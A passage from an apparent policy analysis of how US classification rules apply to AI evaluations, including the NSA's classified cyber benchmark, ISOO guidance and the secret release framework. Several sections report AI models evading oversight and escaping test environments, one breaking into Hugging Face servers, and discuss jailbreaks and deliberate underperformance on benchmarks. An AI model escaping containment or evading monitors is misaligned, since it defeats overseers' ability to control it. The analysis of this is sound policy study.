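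If the government has already classified a similar finding, the company's publication does not declassify the government's version, since only an authorised official can do that. Publication does weaken the case for secrecy, because an official who has to describe the damage from releasing the government's version must now point to something the public version lacks, such as greater detail or the government's confirmation that the finding is true.

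The six examples below assume that the government already owns, produced or controls the information.

### An overall cyber score

Suppose the NSA gives a model a single figure for its skill at attacking computer systems. The figure describes a capability of a system, and it relates to national defence if the model could attack or defend military networks. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a series of these figures could learn which model to steal and how quickly American abilities were growing. If the NSA used the model in its own operations, the figure would also give some indication of what the agency can do.

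But a single number contains no instructions, and foreign governments already know the general fact. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September 2026 China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Developers are open about it too. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangerous abilities, has warned that models can hack systems.

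An official would therefore have to describe the harm that disclosing the figure itself would cause. This is difficult for an overall score but much easier for a breakdown that shows, for example, success against one make of military radio. If the developer has published a comparable score, the overall score is a poor candidate for classification unless the NSA's test measures something the public test does not.

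### A finding that a model helps novices with a pathogen

A test might find that beginners with a model's help get closer to producing a dangerous pathogen than beginners with only the internet. If the pathogen could serve as a weapon, the finding falls under category (h), which does not require a separate link to national security. The damage is also easy to describe. A report that names the model and the steps where it helped would save a terrorist much trial and error, and the harm from one success could be exceptionally grave.

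The bare conclusion that a model gives this kind of help is different, because doctors, legislators and other developers can act on the warning, while a would-be attacker who reads it still has to do the work. Secrecy would not remove the ability from a model that people are already using. It is sensible to divide the report, and the order supports this by requiring officials to put a small classified portion into a separate addendum whenever practicable. The conclusion could then be public while the pathogen, the laboratory steps and the model's answers stayed secret.

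If the developer has already announced that its model gives such help, classifying the conclusion protects very little, though the details can still qualify for classification. A finding that a model gives no useful help is harder to classify, although an official might argue that an attacker could learn what to avoid from the list of failed attempts.

### A method that defeats a model's safeguards

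A jailbreak is a vulnerability of the model, but whether it relates to national security depends on what the safeguards prevent. A jailbreak that obtains help with attacks on power stations could qualify, as could one that works on a model inside a defence agency, but one that only makes a model write rude poems does not. Publishing a jailbreak would let anyone with an account use it the same day, without stealing the model. Of the six examples, this one probably has the most direct link between disclosure and harm.

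Classifying the method also slows the repair, because the developer's engineers have to know the method to fix the weakness and would need clearances to read about it. Other developers may have the same weakness but no cleared staff. Outside researchers often find such methods independently, so an agency cannot assume that it is the only one that knows. A short period of confidentiality agreed with the developer would protect users with fewer obstacles to the repair. If an official does classify the method, the repair of the weakness is the obvious event to trigger declassification.

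Once somebody has posted an attack method online, attackers have it, and classifying it mainly hampers the people trying to fix the vulnerability. The government could still have good reason to classify a list of its own systems that are vulnerable to the method.

### A security review of an AI company

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on reviews of how well Anthropic and OpenAI protect their models. According to a Reuters summary in the Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or just below level 3 of 5 on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Reuters could not verify the report. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* explains that the scale measures protection of model weights against both cyberattacks and physical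 theft. Safeguards at level 3 may stop criminals but could fail against skilled hackers working for a government.

Anthropic disputed the account of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Yet in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had said that its safeguards could not handle sophisticated insiders or state attackers using previously unknown flaws. The company added that no frontier developer met that standard.

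A government review of the same kind would concern the vulnerabilities of an installation or a system. A private data centre relates to national security if a foreign military would benefit from the weights inside it. The case for classifying a list of unrepaired weaknesses is very strong, because a foreign service could use the list to find where to break in. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told the newspaper that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting staff access. An attacker would want to know which systems are connected, who supplies them and who can get in.

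An overall rating gives an attacker far less, but customers, investors and Congress can use it to judge whether a company's security matches its claims about the danger of its models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories should "be required to do a lot more", and it is hard to argue for such a requirement while the ratings are secret. An official who classified a poor rating to spare the company embarrassment would break the rule against classifying for that reason. Companies also accept some exposure themselves. In September 2026 someone used Claude to break into ChatGPT as part of a bug-hunting programme, and the press reported the result (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*).

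Keeping a government review secret would still have some value after the newspaper's report. The rating in that report came from unnamed people, and one of the companies disputed the account, so official confirmation would tell a foreign intelligence service something new. That would be an argument for classifying the government's rating, but the argument for classifying the list of weaknesses is stronger.

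### A finding that a model evades oversight

Developers monitor their models for unintended behaviour, and sometimes a model gets around the controls. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its most powerful models had breached a system during safety testing, shortly after an OpenAI model had breached its testing environment, according to International Business Times' *An OpenAI Model Recently Breached Its Testing Environment, Raising Security Concerns* (2026).

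Such a finding concerns both a capability of the model and a vulnerability of the system that was supposed to contain it. If the model works on a defence network, the finding clearly relates to national security, and a description of how the monitoring failed could help a spy with access to that network. A less familiar argument for secrecy is that developers train models on text from the internet, so a published account of how a model escaped notice could become training material for later models.

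For an ordinary laboratory test, however, it is hard to identify damage that disclosure would cause. The danger comes from the model's behaviour, and other developers are more likely to prevent the same behaviour if they know about it. Classifying the finding also comes close to serving the forbidden purposes, because the finding may reveal a mistake by an agency or a company. The general finding should normally stay unclassified, with any details about a government network kept separate.

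This case is stronger because Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced incidents in which models broke out of tests. An official can hardly claim that it would harm national defence for people to learn that this sometimes happens.

### A training technique

A technique that makes training much cheaper, or makes a model much better at attacking computers, is a technological matter under category (e). It can be more valuable to a rival than a copy of one model, because the rival can apply it to every model it builds afterwards, and no one can take the knowledge back. If the technique's main use is military, an official can fairly easily describe the damage that disclosure would cause.

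Most techniques are more general. A better way to train a language model improves its translation, programming and hacking at once, so it relates to defence only as it relates to nearly everything else the model can do. Basic research can be classified only if its link to defence is clear. Secrecy may also delay the spread of a technique only briefly, since several companies are working on the same problems and researchers move between them. Keeping a technique from a foreign military is a legitimate reason to classify it, but classifying it to keep one developer ahead of another would restrain competition.

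Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without learning the original technique. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency warned that Chinese companies were using distillation on American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. The warning shows that foreign competitors want what American models can do, which supports protecting the methods behind them. It also shows that keeping those methods secret will not be enough while anybody can question the finished model.

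Distillation has been in the scientific literature for more than a decade, so classifying a government description of it would achieve nothing. When an agency uses a public technique, it can still protect information about which model it trained, what data it used, and what the model can do as a result.

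## How one classification decision spreads to reports, test sets and models

Few officials can decide that a fact must be secret. In the 2024 fiscal year, 19 agencies reported 1,661 delegations of that authority, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Many more people do derivative classification, which means applying these officials' decisions to new material. In the 2015 fiscal year, agencies reported 53,425 original decisions and 52,778,354 derivative ones, nearly a thousand for each original, according to Price (2016), in *Access to Information*. An official's judgement about one AI model can therefore determine the markings on test problems, result tables and e-mails written by people who have never met the official.

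### From the decision to the document

Suppose an official with the necessary authority decides that a model's success rate against a certain military radio is Secret. The agency must promptly add that decision to a classification guide, a written list of what is classified, at what level and for how long. Under Executive Order 13526, an official with authority to classify at the highest level in the guide must approve it personally and in writing. A CAISI guide with even one Top Secret entry would therefore need approval from outside the Commerce Department.

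An analyst who later writes about the radio looks up the marking in the guide or copies it from an earlier report. The analyst does not need original classification authority to do this, but must be identified on the document and respect the original decision. An analyst who thinks it is wrong can challenge it but cannot leave the marking off. Derivative classifiers must take training every two years, with an emphasis on avoiding overclassification, or lose the power to apply markings.

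A new document takes the highest classification level and the longest period of secrecy found in its sources. If a report draws on a memorandum classified Confidential until 2028 and a study classified Secret until 2036, the whole report is Secret until 2036. The analyst must also list the sources so that someone can later trace each marking to a classification decision.

When a document's marking comes from a classification guide, the document normally cannot stay secret for more than 25 years from its date. If the guide gives the period as a number of years, a 2030 report can stay secret until a later date than a 2026 report that contains the same fact. According to a 2025 ISOO notice, an agency may write a longer period into a guide if the government's classification appeals panel has approved it.

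### What a guide entry contains

When President Obama signed the order, agencies were using more than 2,000 guides. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, compared them to software for the classification system. A guide must name the official responsible, give each piece of information a classification level, state the reason and set a date or event that ends the secrecy. The entries below are for an imaginary defence agency that tests how well AI models can attack computers.

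| Information | Level | Reason | When secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that the agency runs such tests | Unclassified | None needed | Does not apply |
| The overall score of a publicly available model | Unclassified | None needed | Does not apply |
| A model's success rate against a named piece of military equipment | Secret | Vulnerability of a system: tells an enemy what to attack | When the equipment leaves service, or after 10 years if that is sooner |
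| An unrepaired flaw in a government network | Secret | Vulnerability of a system: tells an enemy where to break in | On repair, or after 10 years if that is sooner |
| A hacking technique that the agency uses, and any test problem built on it | Top Secret | Intelligence method: lets targets block the technique | After 25 years |

The two unclassified entries are as useful as the others. Without them, an analyst could only infer from the lack of an entry that publishing an overall score was allowed, and a cautious one would probably mark the score Secret.

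### Marking a report paragraph by paragraph

ISOO's handbook *Marking Classified National Security Information* (2010) lists the markings a classified document must have. Each portion, usually a paragraph, has its own marking: (U) for unclassified, (C) for Confidential, (S) for Secret or (TS) for Top Secret. The document also has an overall marking and a block with the details of the classification.

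Suppose the imaginary agency finishes a five-paragraph report in September 2026. Using the guide above, an analyst would mark it like this:

| What the paragraph contains | Marking | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agency tested a publicly available model on 200 hacking problems | (U) | The guide lists the existence of the tests as unclassified |
| The model solved 61% of the problems, and its predecessor solved 44% | (U) | Both figures are overall scores of public models |
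| The model took control of the Army's older field radio in nine of ten attempts | (S) | This is a success rate against named military equipment |
| A description of a technique that the agency uses to enter foreign networks, which the model worked out for itself in two cases | (TS) | Publication would reveal the technique |
| Advice to replace the older radio first and to repeat the test when the developer updates the model | (S) | The advice contains no score, but it reveals which radio is weak |

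The whole report is Top Secret until September 2051, although two of its five paragraphs contain nothing secret. The report has a single expiry date, taken from the paragraph on the technique, so the paragraphs about the radio also stay classified until then, even though they should become public by 2036 under the guide. Someone would have to check the guide to learn that part of the report could come out 15 years earlier.

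The last paragraph shows that drafting affects how much of a report takes the higher marking. Its advice to repeat the test is harmless, but takes the higher marking because it shares a paragraph with the advice about the radio. Splitting the paragraph would let that sentence take a lower marking.

The order's rule on classified addenda applies to derivative classifiers too. The analyst could produce a main report with the first two paragraphs and the advice to repeat the test. One addendum, classified Secret until 2036 at the latest, would cover the radio, and another, classified Top Secret until 2051, would cover the technique. The Army's radio engineers could then read everything they need with a Secret clearance, and the agency could publish the main report. Before publishing, the analyst should check that readers cannot infer the secret from what is omitted. If the main report had scores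 for every Army radio except one, readers would guess which radio was weak.

In practice, most classification and declassification decisions concern entire documents rather than individual portions, according to FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018), which is based largely on an interview with ISOO's director at the time. The order also lets ISOO's director grant agencies temporary waivers from marking individual portions.

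### When unclassified facts become classified together

Under section 1.7(e) of the order, an official may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. The quantity of items is not enough by itself. ISOO issued a notice clarifying the rule in 2017 and still listed the notice in late 2026.

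A table might list a model's scores on 60 tasks, each an attack on a different network device sold to the public. Every score is unclassified. If the agency adds a column showing which devices protect a particular naval base, the table reveals which of the base's defences the model can defeat. That relationship is new, and the damage from disclosing it is easy to describe. The choice of tasks could also be revealing without any extra column, for instance if a single foreign army used all 60 devices.

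An official who wanted to classify the average of the 60 scores would need a ground other than compilation, because anyone with the scores can calculate the average and it shows no relationship that they do not already contain. Whoever classifies a table as a compilation would do well to write down which relationship is sensitive. Otherwise a colleague who wants to quote one row cannot tell whether the row is secret, and will probably treat it as if it were.

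An AI model can assemble public facts much faster than a person can. Suppose someone asks a commercial model to combine satellite pictures, job advertisements and procurement notices, and the answer correctly identifies the purpose of a secret military site. If the user is a private citizen at home, the executive order on classification would not cover the answer, even if a classified file contains an identical one. If the user is an intelligence analyst at work, an official could classify the answer as a compilation because the government produced it. The public sources would stay unclassified in both cases. Nuclear weapons information can be an exception because a statute governs it.

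It is less clear how this ease of assembly should affect the rule. It weakens the argument for classifying some compilations, because a foreign intelligence service with the same model and sources can reproduce them in an afternoon, so secrecy protects little beyond the government's confirmation. But it also makes each unclassified release riskier, since an agency cannot foresee what a model will combine it with. Section 1.7(e) does not let officials classify a harmless item merely because it might later become part of a harmful collection. An agency worried about that can classify the item only if it meets the standards by itself, and otherwise needs another legal ground to withhold it.

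### Test sets and models that learn from classified data

Classified content passes easily from one stage of AI testing to the next. If a test problem uses a Top Secret hacking technique, the problem is Top Secret. A log of a model's attempt is also Top Secret if it repeats the technique, and so are the grader's notes. An agency that then collects the logs to train another model has a classified training set. Programs that prepare text for training often strip out headers and labels, but under the order, information stays classified at its assigned level even if other required markings are missing.

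The order has no provision on model weights. Suppose an agency trains a public model further on Secret incident reports. Derivative classification covers information that someone paraphrases or puts into a new form, so it would cover the new weights if they hold the content of the reports. To some extent they may, since language models can sometimes repeat their training text word for word. A reviewer cannot rule this out by reading the weights, which are several billion numbers.

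The cautious approach is to protect the entire set of weights at the highest classification level, and for the longest period, of anything in the training data. One Top Secret document among 10,000 Secret ones would then make the whole model Top Secret, and an analyst cannot mark some weights (S) and others (TS) as they would paragraphs. The list of sources could run to thousands of documents. The company's original model would be unaffected, because only the agency's copy was trained on the classified material.

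An agency could argue that a model learned only the style of the reports and none of their secrets. It might test this by questioning the model at length, but even if thousands of questions drew out no classified information, another might. An official would need strong evidence before treating the weights as unclassified.

Leaving the documents outside the model is easier than training the model on them. In this design, called retrieval, software searches a store of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the user's question. The software can check the user's clearance before it fetches anything, and the answer can list its sources with their markings. Retrieval fits the rules on derivative classification much better than training does, because an analyst can see where a statement came from.

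Training a model on classified documents also complicates later changes to their classification. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the directive that implements the order, requires an official who extends a document's classification period to make reasonable attempts to notify every known holder. An agency can do this for its models only if it has recorded which documents each one was trained on.

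The marking on a model's output depends on what the output reveals. A summary that discloses a Secret fact is Secret, whether a person or a program wrote it, and an answer about the weather is unclassified even if it comes from a Top Secret model. Someone has to judge answers that might contain classified information. The order requires a named, trained person to be responsible for each derivative marking, so software can only suggest markings. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI assistant summarises notes from a Top Secret briefing, leaves out the lines that have no markings and asks a human classifier to confirm the markings it suggests for those lines.

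### What ISOO tells agencies about AI

On 30 March 2026, ISOO issued Notice 2026-01 on using classified and controlled unclassified information with AI (ISOO, 2026). ISOO's notices bind agencies, and this is the only one on its list whose title mentions AI. It applies the existing safeguarding rules, unchanged, to AI systems.

The main rule prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for classified material. The same paragraph protects controlled unclassified information. An NSA analyst, for example, may not paste a Secret paragraph into a public chatbot to shorten it, even if the company promises to delete the text. The notice also advises agencies to consult their technology, security and classification staff before allowing such information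 on any AI system, and to update their policies.

To help with those discussions, the notice defines three kinds of system:

- An open system takes in new information and may change its behaviour as a result, like a chatbot that learns from its users.
- A closed system stays as it is until a developer changes it, like a model that receives no updates or only planned ones.
- An asymmetric system takes in outside information but does not pass on what the user enters.

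The notice uses "open" in a different sense from "open-weight", so a model that anyone can download could be a closed system if it runs on an isolated government computer. The definitions also fit language models imperfectly. ISOO lists predictable output as a feature of closed systems, but developers usually add some randomness to a language model's answers, so even a model that never changes can give different answers to the same question.

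The asymmetric category is also hard to reconcile with the prohibition. According to the notice, these systems are better at protecting what users enter, and they may learn from public web data. But a system that reads the web directly is connected to the internet, so the prohibition appears to apply. An agency could avoid the problem by periodically copying web pages onto an isolated network.

The notice covers what goes into an AI system. It has no rule on how to mark a model trained on classified data or on who must review the output. Agencies must work out the answers from the general rules on derivative classification, and two agencies could reasonably reach different conclusions.

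### The evidence on overclassification

Official figures show that the classification system is large and expensive, but they are a poor guide to how much of the secrecy is unnecessary. The government spent over $18.39 billion on security classification in fiscal year 2017, according to infoDOCKET (2018). Contractors spent another $1.5 billion, FCW reported, and government spending had almost doubled since 2009.

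ISOO has since become more doubtful about such numbers. Its 2024 report contains no total cost and no count of classification decisions. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed their accounting. It has since released its report for the 2025 fiscal year.

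The older counts of derivative decisions have problems too, because they can make a long e-mail exchange about one secret look like many secrets. One agency told ISOO's inspectors that it had created hundreds of classified documents, but most turned out to be e-mail replies or forwards.

Inspections provide some of the evidence about needless classification. In 2024 ISOO examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, which makes a marking hard to check but not necessarily wrong. The sample was also small, and four of the five agencies mainly used information that other agencies had classified. The 34% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many classified documents should be public.

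Reviews of guides provide better evidence. In the first government-wide review, agencies examined 3,103 guides and cancelled or consolidated 869 of them (Price 2012, *Gov Docs*). This suggests that many guides were obsolete or redundant, although merging two guides does not necessarily release anything. In his letter to the president in the 2024 report, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, included overclassification among the classification system's "longstanding systemic issues". He is well placed to know, but he did not estimate how common it is. For a sound estimate, experts who understand each subject well enough to judge the harm from disclosure would need to decide afresh on a random sample of documents.

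The condition of the classification guides is probably the most important finding for AI, because a fault in a guide can affect every document that relies on it. In 2024, ISOO reviewed nine guides from the Departments of Commerce and State and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and found eight deficient. Two did not give a classification level for each piece of information, and three lacked specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency with a sound guide, none of the employees ISOO interviewed used it or knew it existed.

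An AI testing programme could easily end up with a bad classification guide. An entry that reads only "vulnerabilities of AI systems: Secret", for example, might refer to ways around a model's safeguards, weak locks at a company's data centre, or flaws that a model has found in other software. An analyst who is unsure while writing a report will probably mark all three Secret, because a leak can end a career and an unnecessary marking usually goes unnoticed. Other analysts will then cite that report, and someone may train a model on its results. Staff in an established field can compare a doubtful marking with decades of earlier decisions, but AI testing has few precedents, so the first guides will have an unusually large influence on what outside researchers and the developers' own engineers can learn.

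Errors may also last for years. Agencies conduct the general review of their guides every five years, according to the *DNI Supplemental Study*, a 2017 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on ways to classify less. Several generations of frontier models can appear in that time. The order lets agencies update a guide sooner, and one that covers AI tests probably needs review whenever a publicly available model matches the abilities that the guide treats as secret.

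## The classified benchmark for AI cyber capabilities

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials use the classified benchmark to identify the AI models that are best at attacking computer systems. The order calls these models "covered frontier models". Under the unpublished voluntary framework, officials then ask the models' developers to give the government access before other outside users.

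### What section 3 of the order requires

Section 3 of the order assigns the job of building the benchmark to the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the Director of the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency). They had 60 days, until 1 August. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce, so the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has only an advisory role. According to the Hoover Institution, the order was a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump withdrew. It provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work.

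Under section 3(a), the departments must "develop and maintain" a classified process for assessing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must first consult several other officials. Taken literally, this lets the director set the threshold. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as also giving the director the final decision on each model. In a 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd assumes that the agencies set the threshold together and that the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Liu's reading fits the rest of the section best, because section 3(b) lets developers ask the government whether a model qualifies and names no other official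 to answer them.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help a beginner make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers. The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" or specify whether the threshold is a single score or a set of tasks, such as taking over a power company's network without human help.

The order also leaves unclear exactly which parts of the process are secret, including whether the finding that a particular model is covered is also classified. If it is, the developer can learn of the finding only through cleared employees and is not allowed to announce it, though customers might guess it from a late release.

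Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which receive the model early partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

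The 30 days come before the partners' access, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. A developer that planned to give a covered model to banks and utilities on 1 March could give the government access on 30 January and release the model to everyone else in April. The order does not define "access", which might mean an account for sending the model questions or a copy of its weights.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline the review without breaching the order. But section 3(c) limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Section 3(c) did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed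 the order.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the order. The texts can be reconciled, but his argument about practice is stronger. He argues that a government request to limit a release carries an implied threat when the government has just forced a competitor's models off the market. On 26 June, two weeks after the export directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration reportedly approved a broad launch in July.

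OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree. Both episodes also happened before the government finished the framework, so they are weak evidence of how the framework works.

### Earlier orders for classified AI testing

President Joe Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI had already directed the NSA to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. It gave the Energy Department a similar task for nuclear and radiological risks. The memorandum did not create a category of covered models or tie a test score to early government access.

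On 5 June 2026, three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster. It directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they use are reliable and controllable. The NSA also takes part in work with companies to protect data centres and models, and this work could include joint testing.

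Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, but it is unclear whether Memorandum 11 formally replaced the 2024 memorandum. The uncertainty matters little for cyber testing, because Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, gives the NSA a similar duty, but it matters more for the Energy Department's nuclear tests, which that order does not cover.

### The pause in CAISI's public reports

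On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. No written version of the instruction is public.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He wrote that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

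CAISI was publishing again within a month, at least about Chinese models. On 23 July it released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which it wrote with Britain's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the assessment did not name. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, is also public.

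The centre has also continued to publish on methods. In October, Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI. In November, the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

The government seems to have stopped publishing its own results for named American models. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor published test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. An average for unnamed models still shows that American developers are ahead, but readers cannot use it to compare two American models or check a developer's claims about its own model. The administration has not announced an end to the pause.

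### A framework that is withheld but not classified

An official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework for developers by the deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). White House staff went through it with industry the next day. Fortune (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that reviewed it, and the AI Now Institute named Meta, Google and Nvidia as other firms that would know the details.

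The order supports the unnamed official's remark that the framework is unclassified. Section 3 calls the benchmarking process "classified" but does not use that word for the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy takes the same view in its *Complaint* (2026), the lawsuit it filed on 1 September to obtain the framework, but the complaint relies on the same order and reported remarks, so it is not independent evidence.

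The framework is unclassified but probably refers to classified material, because the secret threshold determines which models it covers. Protect Democracy therefore requested the framework's text, participants, terms of participation and criteria for early access, but not the benchmarks or the threshold. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government first responded with 132 pages of almost entirely redacted records.

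The White House has not explained why it is withholding the framework. Fortune wrote that it was unclear whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid comments from outside experts. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling".

Outsiders know little about the framework's contents. It applies to models whose developers do not release their code, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). If so, a powerful model that anyone can download might escape the review, even though its developer cannot withdraw it after release. Sources told Axios, without elaborating, that officials and companies discussed open-source models at the August meetings. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. The European Union declined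 to comment, and Britain did not respond.

In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, reported in October that it was still unpublished. The White House had not announced the framework's release by early December 2026.

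In October, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy, according to Reuters. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department were one reason for moving CAISI's leaders closer to the White House.

### The case for a secret test

Secrecy helps keep test problems out of training data. Max Fenkell, who leads policy at Scale AI, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they become good at the test without becoming equally good at the skill. He told FedScoop that governments need tests with questions models have never seen (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

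Developers usually want a high score because it attracts customers. But a covered model may reach the market a month or more later, so a developer in a hurry might prefer a score just below the threshold. If the developer knew the benchmark's problems, it could train the model to refuse or fail them while leaving its general hacking ability intact. Keeping the problems secret makes this kind of cheating much harder.

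If the test were published, adversaries could also use it. The choice of problems would show them which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous, and they could train their own models to solve those problems. Publication could expose the agency's techniques. Even knowing the threshold would help a foreign intelligence service choose which models to steal.

These arguments are strongest for the problems themselves and weaker for the general method and the results. With DualChem, for example, Scale kept the questions private but told FedScoop that there were 600, selected by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge. It tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The company also found that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway, a finding that other developers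 can act on without seeing the questions.

An ordinary confidentiality agreement can keep test questions out of training data without classification, but a test that contains secret attack techniques needs stronger protection. Neither reason explains why the White House is withholding the framework, which is mostly procedures and contract terms. Some of its details, however, such as how officials connect to an unreleased model, could help an attacker.

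### The case against secrecy

Secret tests can contain mistakes that nobody outside notices. Suppose a technician misconfigures one of the NSA's practice networks, so that even a correct attack fails. A very capable model would score zero on every task that uses the network and might fall below the threshold. Its developer could then release it without the early review. On a public benchmark, other researchers running the same tasks would probably find the fault. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point about the designation process, which has no outside experts to catch errors.

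Publishing can also help developers deal with new dangers. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the causes. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. It drew on about 1,300 transcripts, and the two groups found that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. Protect Democracy contrasts this disclosure with the government's framework, because outside evaluators cannot tell whether the framework tests for the same failure.

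The comparison is imperfect because reading a report on a past incident doesn't spoil a future test. It supports publishing methods and findings more than test problems.

Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to plan. Under the order, agencies share assessments with them only "as appropriate", and a company without cleared staff could not read a classified one. A start-up may spend a year training a model without knowing whether it will face a delay. It can ask the government during development, but it would have to hand over details of the unfinished model to get an answer. Companies that missed the August meetings do not know the procedure either. Tucker (2026) wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI even though many of its details are confidential.

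The large companies that have read the framework can adjust their release schedules and security arrangements to it, which gives them an advantage over competitors that have not. Stan reported that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Early access to covered models could be an even greater advantage, because a trusted partner can repair its systems or build new products before its rivals see the model.

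Secret criteria also leave room for favouritism. Writing for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access before an election, or approving a model from a company in which his family has invested. He presents these as possibilities, without evidence that either has happened. Without published criteria, an outsider would struggle to detect such a case or to show that a suspicion was unfounded.

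The NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this concentrates authority without any outside validation. The NSA may also want to use covered models itself, which could give it an interest in a low threshold, because more developers would then give the government early access. But the agency probably knows more about real attacks than any other candidate for the role. The order requires the director to consult other officials but does not let them overrule the director.

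### How outsiders could estimate the threshold

Even if nobody leaks the threshold, outsiders may be able to estimate it from public test scores. For example, they might do this if they had four models' scores on a public hacking test and knew that the NSA had assessed all four and found two of them covered.

| Model | Public score | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | No |
| B | 55 | No |
| C | 61 | Yes |
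| D | 70 | Yes |

If the public and secret tests rank models in the same order, the secret threshold corresponds to a public score above 55 and no higher than 61. Model B scored 55 on the public test and fell short on the secret one, while Model C scored 61 and passed.

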